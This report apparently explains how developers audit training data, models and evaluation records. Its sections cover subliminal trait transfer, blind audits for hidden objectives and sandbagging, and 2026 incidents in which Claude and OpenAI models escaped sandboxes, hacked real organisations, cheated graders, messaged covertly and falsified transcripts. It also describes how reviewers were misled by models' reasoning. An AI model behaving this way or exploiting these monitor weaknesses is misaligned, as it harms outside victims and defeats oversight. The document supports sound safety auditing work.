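Several defences from 2026 change how the student trains. Yanagisawa and colleagues add a penalty, gradually relaxed, that keeps the student's answers close to the base model's early in training. On number lists, the penalty cut the average rise in the trait from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. On the mathematics solutions, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9. The students' accuracy still improved by 22 points, compared with 23 without the penalty, though for one of the five models the improvement was 7 points smaller. Two simpler remedies, rewording the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers, were less consistent.

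Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested another training constraint on a more serious trait, malicious responses. The constraint reduced their transfer from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. A developer would still be unlikely to consider the resulting model clean.

These methods help only if the developer is willing to train again, and they don't identify the trait. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to identify it without knowing what to look for. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how each dataset changes the weights. Changes that reflect skills should vary between datasets, since a coding dataset and a set of dialogues teach different things, but a trait that the teacher puts into everything should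 change the weights in much the same way each time. The method therefore looks for the direction in which the average change is large compared with its variation. Exaggerating the change in that direction can make the trait obvious. For example, a model with a favourite animal may mention it in answers to unrelated questions.

This method could suit a retrospective audit, because a developer that kept its old datasets could apply it long after the original training. Egan and colleagues used it to recover hidden animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret it. It can also fail if the trait varies between datasets or if the model needs the trait for its tasks. Both problems might arise with a compromised coding model whose fault appears only in code.

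### Narrow data with broad effects

Reviewers may also understand the data correctly but misjudge what it will do to a model. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that they became misaligned on questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

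A security expert could at least see that the code was insecure. Nief and colleagues describe later work in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated bird names. The models sometimes adopted the persona of someone from the period when people used those names. A reviewer who checked the names for accuracy would presumably have approved them.

If a compromised labeller preferred insecure code, the labels might also have changed how the model treats users or responds to dangerous requests. Withdrawing the released model's coding evaluations would not address such changes, so the developer should also repeat its general safety tests, even if every bad label concerned programming.

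### Blind audits of models

Researchers use blind auditing experiments to test how well auditors can detect a fault in a trained model. One team plants a fault, and another searches for it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored, and trained it not to reveal this. Three of four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026). The 2025 study also introduced a technique that later auditors adopted. They have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it withholds as an assistant.

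Three successes out of four on one model are too few to give a dependable detection rate, and a team can't search for the same fault again once it knows what the fault is. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe it. They also used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour.

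The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied fragments of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
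| Chat, plus many replies with the opening words already chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best results came from setups in which another model generated a wide range of prompts for the agent. Extra information could also make the agent worse. For example, the "honesty" adjustment often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. Tools that examined a model's internals helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools.

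How often the agent detected a behaviour depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, it noticed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. It rarely noticed when models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent could make the models write user messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue helped it find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

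The models' training mattered just as much. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no extra tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These success rates make a clean audit fairly weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a hidden behaviour at 50%, and an agent with a 58% success rate finds nothing. Even if the agent never raises a false alarm, that chance falls only to about 30%. With a 22% success rate, it falls to about 44%. The main results can't show how often agents raise false alarms, because every target had a planted behaviour.

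A newer method did better under more favourable conditions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) considered 13 of the AuditBench models and kept the seven that displayed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an unmodified model did. The method worked on all seven. By the same calculation as for seeded faults, this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%. It also doesn't show whether the method would work on the other six models, whose behaviour was too weak or unreliable to qualify.

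In one small exercise, auditors could not reliably tell whether models had underperformed on purpose in evaluations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that they classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five once they could train the models.

### Are planted faults realistic?

The main objection to these experiments is that real faults may differ from planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models might be unusually easy to audit. They added each behaviour through brief, specialised training, which can leave a clear trace inside a model. A fault that developed gradually over months of reinforcement learning might be more diffuse and harder to find.

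Planted faults could also be harder to find than real ones. The researchers trained their models not to admit to the behaviour, but a model with an accidental fault may not have had such training. Ordinary conversation might expose an accidental fault quickly, as it did when employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5. It is therefore hard to know whether the detection rate for real faults would be higher or lower than 35%.

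Researchers can measure a detection rate for planted faults because they know how many they planted, whereas nobody knows how many natural faults there are. As with seeded labels, though, the rate applies only to similar faults. In AuditBench, the rate was 51% with one training method and 22% with another, for the same 14 behaviours.

A developer could reduce this problem by planting the kind of fault it suspects into copies of its own models, using its own training methods. If auditors miss most of the planted faults, a clean result on the real model is very weak evidence that it has no such fault.

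### When provenance has to decide

The subliminal learning experiments suggest that developers should discard training data, however harmless it looks, if a compromised model wrote or selected it and the model to be trained on it has the same base model. Reviewing the content does not test for the relevant fault. Gisler and colleagues similarly suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it, since filtering the content seems insufficient.

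The rule will discard a lot of sound data. Only two of the five animal preferences in the experiment transferred strongly, and the effect may be absent under some training methods. But text from a model is usually much cheaper to replace than text from people. The developer can keep questions that people wrote and have a trusted model answer them again. This is safer than having it reword the old answers, because rewording may preserve the signal.

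When the base models differ, the case for discarding everything is weaker, and it makes sense to consider what went wrong. If somebody deliberately subverted the source, Draganov and colleagues' results are a good reason to discard its data anyway. If the source had an accidental fault with an obvious sign, filtering out the affected items may be enough, provided the developer then tests the new model for the fault. If the models share a base, even an accidental fault could survive filtering. For example, removing every mention of goblins from a model's output might not stop a new model trained on that output from inheriting the tendency to mention them.

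A developer can still decide whether to keep material by inspecting its content, provided nobody will train on it. Subliminal learning requires training, so a person can read a tainted model's test questions, check them and use them in an evaluation without passing on the model's traits. The developer can also keep regrading stored transcripts that nobody has altered. It should mark all this material clearly, because a later team might otherwise add it to a training set.

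Reviewers can judge a careless human contractor's work largely by its content, because the experiments concern text and choices that came from models, and a person has no base model in common with the student. Relying on content is riskier if the contractor may have planted a few damaging examples. Contractors may also use chatbots for their work, in which case the record should identify the chatbot as well as the person. If the developer can't establish whether a compromised model wrote a batch of training data, reading the batch won't reveal it, and the cautious choice is to replace the batch.

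## AI developers' searches of past evaluation and training records

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI searched millions of their old records for misbehaviour by their models and for misconfigured test environments. Neither company was dealing with a proven saboteur, so their searches mainly show how well a developer can find faults that its models made little effort to hide from staff.

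### Anthropic's three searches

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from an evaluation that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff stopped all cyber evaluations the day the search began and had found attacks on three real organisations by the next day. They started contacting the victims on 27 July and published the report on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations they had reached by then had noticed an attack.

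The attacks happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which contained an attack. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A small random sample would probably have missed these attacks. If staff had read one run in a hundred, for example, they would have had about a 6% chance of reading any of the six.

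In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth attack, from January, and Anthropic then searched far more widely.

| Search | Records covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 cyber evaluation runs | Agentic search | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | The set of transcripts missed in July | Scan of the whole set | A fourth incident, in one run |
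| After the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work | Automated filter, then review by Claude | The same four incidents, and no others as severe |

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before its widest search, which found nothing else of similar severity. Press coverage in September made this order unclear. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, for example, implies that the widest search uncovered the incidents.

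### Why the July search missed an attack

Anthropic attributes the omission to its use of an agentic search, which it chose because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent decides where to look and what to open. It can miss a whole group of records without anyone noticing, because nobody has a full list to check its choices against.

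The July search also covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the runs it missed had internet access too. The mistake therefore seems to have been in choosing which runs to search, and reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have corrected it.

The January attack involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its practice target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried eight times to end the run, but a misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It eventually found a way onto the internet, got into an outside party's machine, and used a password stored there to take control of the system.

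The January run took place in the same supplier's evaluation environment as the three attacks found in July, and the model got out by the same route as in one of them. Once Anthropic knew that this environment could reach the internet, the safest approach would have been to use lineage records to list every run that had used it, including runs believed to have no internet access. That list would have included the January run. Staff could also have searched for runs in which the model repeatedly tried and failed to quit, since these were a sign that something had gone wrong.

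The quick search was still worth doing because it let Anthropic start warning victims four days after the search began, when a complete search might have taken weeks. But the company described the search poorly. In July, it presented the 141,006 runs as the ones in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In September, it described them as the ones in which Anthropic had believed this was possible. A developer that publishes early results should explain how it chose the records, so that readers know some may be missing.

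### How much the widest search could have missed

Anthropic's last search covered every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. It also covered reinforcement learning environments, the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9% of the total), which Claude then reviewed.

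Both stages caught all four known incidents. As with seeded faults, catching four out of four shows with 95% confidence only that the sensitivity is above about 47%. Showing a sensitivity of at least 90% would require catching 29 out of 29.

Even a search with 47% sensitivity would be unlikely to miss a large group of attacks. If the records had contained five more attacks, and the search had an independent 47% chance of catching each one, it would have missed all five only about 4% of the time. With two more, it would have missed both about 28% of the time, and with one more, it would have missed it about 53% of the time. Finding no more attacks is therefore fairly good evidence that there were not many more like these, but weak evidence that there were none.

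All of these figures depend on the known attacks being representative of any unknown ones, which is doubtful. All four happened in one supplier's environment, during exercises in which the model's task was to hack something. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the longest contained around 2,000 actions, so the scan had many chances to detect a network address. A model that did something harmful in a single step of an ordinary coding task would leave much less to find. Anthropic also knew about the four attacks when it designed the search, so staff would presumably have revised any early version that missed one until it found them all.

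Adding known faulty transcripts to the records before the first stage would give a better estimate of the search's sensitivity, meaning the share of faulty transcripts it finds. Anthropic's account includes no such estimate for either stage.

The clean result is also limited by the choice of filter, because a scan for signs of internet access would miss a model that mislabels data or weakens code without going online. Anthropic reported only that it had found nothing of similar or worse severity, so the remaining transcripts may still contain less severe problems. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had used various misconfigurations in its sandboxes, but none of these cases led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

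A complete audit would need the records of every outside tester as well as the developer's, because outside testers may hold some of the evidence. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic did not include this incident among the four and said it would assess those transcripts separately.

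### When the model's reasoning persuades the reviewer

Models that review transcripts usually see the written reasoning of the model they are checking, and that reasoning can mislead them.

In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

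Anthropic later gave this transcript to an automated reviewer like the one it uses to check internal work after the fact. In this reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8 looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and a second filter checks what it flags. The reviewer flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the reviewer would probably have missed the incident. It had accepted the claim that everything was simulated, and so judged the actions to be allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results, the share flagged rose to about 50%.

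Removing the reasoning could make a reviewer miss other incidents. Anthropic ran the same test on a transcript from an unreleased research model that had broken into another organisation's system. The reviewer flagged the incident when the transcript included the reasoning, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The reviewer flagged nothing when shown only the actions and results, perhaps because these didn't make the harm clear.

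An auditor should therefore have each transcript reviewed twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without, and investigate anything that either review flags. The reasoning may contain a confession, but it shouldn't excuse an action that looks harmful on its own. The same applies to a contractor's notes or an employee's comments on a code change.

Reviewing transcripts without the reasoning may also produce more false alarms, and Anthropic's result doesn't show how many. In a hacking exercise, most actions look like an attack because the task is to attack something. Anthropic also tested classifiers that block hacking by ordinary users, which flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of three incident transcripts, including many from before the model had reached the internet. A reviewer that flagged that many steps in every hacking exercise would do little to help find the few runs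 that attacked a real company.

Showing the reviewer the evidence in small pieces can also keep the model's account from influencing the review. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the PyPI run, one at a time and without the surrounding text. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently identify a real system when it didn't also have to justify continuing. However, a reviewer who sees only isolated pieces could miss an attack whose steps each look harmless.

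People can also give the model's account too much weight. Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents relied heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs, and the company later changed that explanation.

Reasoning in old transcripts may be less reliable for some models than for others. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. The company tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. An auditor would need to know which models those runs produced before treating a model's reasoning as evidence.

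### Replaying and questioning

Besides reading transcripts, a developer that still has the model can restart an old run from any point to see what the model does next, or change something in the transcript to see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic did both to work out why its models had attacked real systems.

The unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original transcript may have recorded a lucky outcome. An auditor who relies on one good result in an old evaluation risks mistaking luck for the model's usual behaviour, even if the transcript is accurate.

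Replays can also show what a model's behaviour depended on. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In unaltered replays, it took some action against the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%. The model had already recognised that the company was real and had assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

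Anthropic also paused the PyPI run at different points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. In 13% of its answers, the model acknowledged that it might be. The figure rose to 27% when Anthropic told the model that its answer was a private note. The wording of other questions also affected the answers. It seems safer to use such interviews to find leads than to rely on them as testimony.

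These methods have weaknesses. Replays start partway through a run, so the model may just be continuing what it was already doing. In some tests, another Claude model simulated the results of the tested model's later actions, and those simulations may have been unrealistic. Anthropic also used models to grade most of the answers and says it couldn't check every grade by hand.

### Looking for the cause in training records

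After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI looked for the incident's origins in training. According to its technical report, it reviewed the written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs.

The review found warning signs from about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to misuse an internal software store to get online. By mid-May, agents were leaving notes for each other in the store. An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a cyber evaluation, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI didn't connect its models with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. It acknowledges that some of the early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

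OpenAI was training models during this period, including the research model mainly responsible for the attack, which trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. On 8 July, a few days after OpenAI had tightened access to the software store, agents running this model found a new way to leave messages there. The model may have kept a habit it had learned in training.

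OpenAI therefore measured how often certain behaviours occurred as training went on:

- Cheating on tasks became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most cases involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files.
- Attempts to explore or exploit systems outside the task also increased over part of one of these runs.
- Unauthorised messages between agents stayed at about the same overall rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, increased sharply.

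The review also found cases where training had rewarded this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward for a correct answer. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. It took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received a reward.

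An increase in such cases makes it plausible that training caused the later attack, but does not prove it. The increase could also come partly from how OpenAI searched. It looked for these behaviours partly by reading the models' reasoning, and it describes the models as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive graders. If a model's reasoning became more explicit during training, reviewers would find more cheating even if the true rate stayed the same. Cheating that a model did not write about would be harder to count. OpenAI improved its search after learning what the agents had done at Hugging Face, which probably helped it find similar cases but not necessarily other kinds of misbehaviour.

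A similar search by Anthropic was less conclusive. It looked for the origin of what the company calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task, but could not identify a single cause. Classifiers found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for five recent models, and the rate did not increase during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its environment was a simulation. These cases clustered in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution.

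Anthropic could, however, test one possible explanation because it had kept an earlier checkpoint. While developing Mythos 5, it had left out some training environments that reward a model for stopping when it reaches a legitimate obstacle. After the incidents, researchers trained a new copy from a mid-training checkpoint with more of these environments. The new copy had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

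Anthropic had also acted on problems in its training records before the July incidents. In February, it threw away three days of training for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding unnecessary disclaimers to earn rewards. It resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairing them.

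Some faulty environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed automated monitors' warnings about them as false alarms. An estimate of sensitivity should therefore count a fault as detected only if somebody acts on the warning.

Judging by both companies' records, an auditor with limited time could start with long runs and broken tasks before sampling the rest. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and some of these tasks may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model looked for other targets after the intended one became unreachable. In a third, it had spent most of the run attacking the intended target without success.

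### Finding and stopping related models

OpenAI also had to work out which other models might share the fault. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked the weights, and staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of models derived from the research model. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint from the same family still running and shut it down.

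OpenAI says this checkpoint had little traffic, which may explain why nobody noticed it for six days. A search for busy systems can easily miss a model that few people use. A better starting point would be a list of all stored checkpoints that records which model each one came from. OpenAI later moved the checkpoints it had found to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

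Stopping the derived models was a sensible precaution, because OpenAI could do it without first proving that each one had inherited the behaviour. But checking only derived models may not find every model at risk. The training review found that some other OpenAI models had, in rare cases, also learned to communicate through improvised channels. A model can learn to do this from a shared training environment without being derived from the research model. An auditor should therefore trace the models trained in a faulty environment as well as those derived from a faulty model.

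The agents had also left security keys and code in a shared storage area. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found these and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the original model would not have prevented this. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began to rebuild the affected systems.

In one case, agents tampered with material for future evaluations by replacing a trusted software image, which an evaluation uses to set up a practice computer, with one they controlled. If the evaluation had used the substitute, an agent could have taken control of the computer it was supposed to break into and appeared to complete the task, so scores from any such run would have been unreliable.

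OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other run had downloaded or used the false image. If that is correct, no scores need to be withdrawn because of it. The conclusion depends on how complete the download records are. A developer that has recorded the hash of the image each run actually used can make a stronger check by comparing those hashes with the hash of the trusted image.

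### METR's access to the records

Outside investigators can check a developer's conclusions, but they depend on the developer for the evidence. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR (two) and Redwood Research (one) examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the limits on their work.

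The researchers spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the researchers back after they asked how it had compiled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. Each return visit gave them a more complete understanding.

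Anthropic had also discovered its missed transcripts while preparing files for METR. Having to hand over a complete set of files seems to make a developer check whether any are missing, which an internal team searching only for incidents may never do.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not check OpenAI's account of how the behaviour had developed during training. They did not see the company's report before it was published, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

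Even within this period, the researchers couldn't read all of the transcripts, which were very long and numbered over a thousand, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing from the data. The analysis covered only agents that had used the message board at some point, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

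OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers say that, except where they noted it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the internet forum LessWrong, a reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and called for the kind of access that US investigators get after a transport accident.

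OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked so that agents could fool it. If the agents wanted to steal answers, a developer could help prevent another attack by storing the answers more securely, but agents that want to fool the scoring program would still have a reason to attack.

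They also found that agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts might be compatible if OpenAI means that nobody altered the logs afterwards, since an unaltered log can still contain a misleading entry. Either way, an auditor who wants to regrade old transcripts should first compare them with records that the model couldn't write to, such as network logs.

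METR has since argued for broader investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. They should also test whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

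METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. METR will examine all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Anthropic announced it on 9 September 2026, so the eight weeks will end in early November if the work began around then.

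## Revised scores and claims in published safety reports

A search of old records may turn up evidence that contradicts a safety report the developer has already published. The developer then has to work out which of the report's claims still hold, and tell the people who relied on the claims that don't.

### Breaking a report into claims

A safety report usually leads to one overall judgement, such as "the risk is very low", which rests on many smaller claims. To find out how far one faulty piece of evidence matters, an auditor can take the argument apart:

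1. Write each claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. List the evidence for it, including any other claims it relies on.
3. Note whether the claim needs all of that evidence or could stand on part of it.
4. Note which pieces of evidence share a source, such as the same grader or training run.
5. Strike out the faulty evidence and work upwards, checking whether each claim still has enough support.

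Auditors can apply leave-out analysis to a report's argument by removing the compromised evidence and checking whether each claim still holds. A claim that needs every piece of its evidence is no longer supported, while one with several independent supports only becomes less certain. This assumes the remaining supports don't have the same fault.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is a good document to practise on because it sets out how the evidence fits together. Anthropic judged the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to serious harm to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Such harm requires the model to attempt something harmful and succeed, so Anthropic assessed the model's alignment separately from its own monitoring and security.

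Either assessment can keep the risk low if the other turns out to be wrong, but both rely on some of the same evidence, such as tests of how well the model can act covertly. A model that hides its actions well could conceal bad intentions from the alignment assessment and later get past the monitors. Suppose the developer estimates a 2% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, for a risk of 0.2%. If a faulty test had led the developer to halve both figures, the true risk would be 0.8%, four times as high.

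### When the reward code could see the reasoning

In the same report, Anthropic attributed the accidental training on written reasoning mentioned earlier to a technical error. The error gave the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, that code included preference models, which score answers by how likely people are to prefer them.

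The error was confined to computer-use tasks, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. There was no sign that anybody intended it. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

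To see what this does to the report, suppose the model's written reasoning is no longer a candid record. A reconstruction of part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Effect of losing candid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model does better on complex tasks when it can write out its reasoning | Scores with and without written reasoning | Little, because the tests compare performance |
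| The model can't reliably keep secrets | Tests with a hidden side task or a secret password | Little, provided the model was trying its best |
| The model didn't deliberately do badly on those tests | No sign of a plan in the transcripts, and plausible scores compared with older models | The claim is weaker |
| The worst kinds of misalignment would have shown up in training | Monitoring of training episodes | The claim is weaker wherever the monitors relied on the reasoning |
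| Earlier models had no dangerous hidden goals | No warning signs during months of use | The claim is somewhat weaker, because the error also affected Opus 4.6 |
| Training didn't reward the model for seeking power | A review of the training environments | None |

The results of the secrecy tests remain fairly reliable because Anthropic ran the tests on the trained model, so they might have detected any increase in secrecy that the error caused. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a modest but notable improvement, and still thought its monitoring would work in most situations.

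However, those low scores are reassuring only if the model didn't underperform on purpose. Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to underperform with such good judgment without leaving some trace in its reasoning, which assumes that the reasoning is fairly candid. Anthropic mentions the training error when it discusses secret-keeping, but not when it discusses deliberate underperformance. An auditor would therefore need to map the report's claims to find the error's connection to this argument, because a search for mentions of the error would miss it.

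Losing the reasoning as evidence still wouldn't overturn the report's main judgement. Anthropic had said it had little confidence that any leading model would give a complete account of its reasoning. It relied on the more modest argument that when a model leaves something out of its written reasoning, it also loses most of the benefit of working through it step by step. The report also drew on the model's behaviour when staff used it for real work. Confidence should fall, mainly in the claims about covert behaviour, but the report offers no way to calculate by how much.

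### Redwood's criticism

Redwood Research was more troubled by the repetition than by the effect on this one model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) counts at least two independent accidents. Another accident exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood argues that a company that can't be sure its training went as planned can't fully trust its safety measurements either, and that such mistakes could be disastrous with more powerful models.

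Redwood thinks a simple check, reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received, would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of the examples were faulty and the reader recognised every fault, a sample of 100 would miss the problem about once in 4,000 attempts. The same sample would have at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, so Redwood suggests directing some checks at especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

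It also proposes a test that a computer could run at scale. The computer would change only the reasoning in a transcript and recalculate the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code probably has access to the reasoning.

Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the 4.6 models would have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a reliable process to catch it would have taken about two weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, and Redwood describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as speculation. It also acknowledges that the person checking would have to know that exposed reasoning was a problem, and that a representative sample may not exist before the first model has trained. But the error was already present in two earlier models, so a check after either could have protected Mythos Preview.

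Redwood concedes in its post that Anthropic's risk report relies little on readable reasoning, and one author suspects that these accidents are not the main reason Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. But Anthropic starts training new models partly on reasoning transcripts from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out could still pass to later models. An auditor should therefore include those models in the list of tainted artefacts, even if their own reward code worked correctly.

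### Anthropic's revised account of the 2026 attacks

The attacks by Claude models on real organisations led to a larger revision. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic classed the three incidents it then knew about as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its reasons were that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, that the models had been doing their assigned task, and that they had mostly mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) repeated the classification and added the encouraging detail that the newest model had stopped on its own.

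On 9 September, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company took back part of this account. Some of the July claims survived and others didn't:

| Claim in July | Position in September |
|---|---|
| A misconfiguration gave the models internet access | Unchanged |
| The models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation | Anthropic no longer accepts this as a sufficient explanation |
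| The newest model stopped when it realised its target was real | True of that run, but the model rarely stopped in replays |
| No model was pursuing a goal of its own | Unchanged |
| The safeguards on released models would have blocked the attacks | True of the classifiers that block hacking, but less true of another safeguard |

The other safeguard, a classifier in Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, blocks dangerous actions when the model works unsupervised. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the unreleased research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's attack may have looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise.

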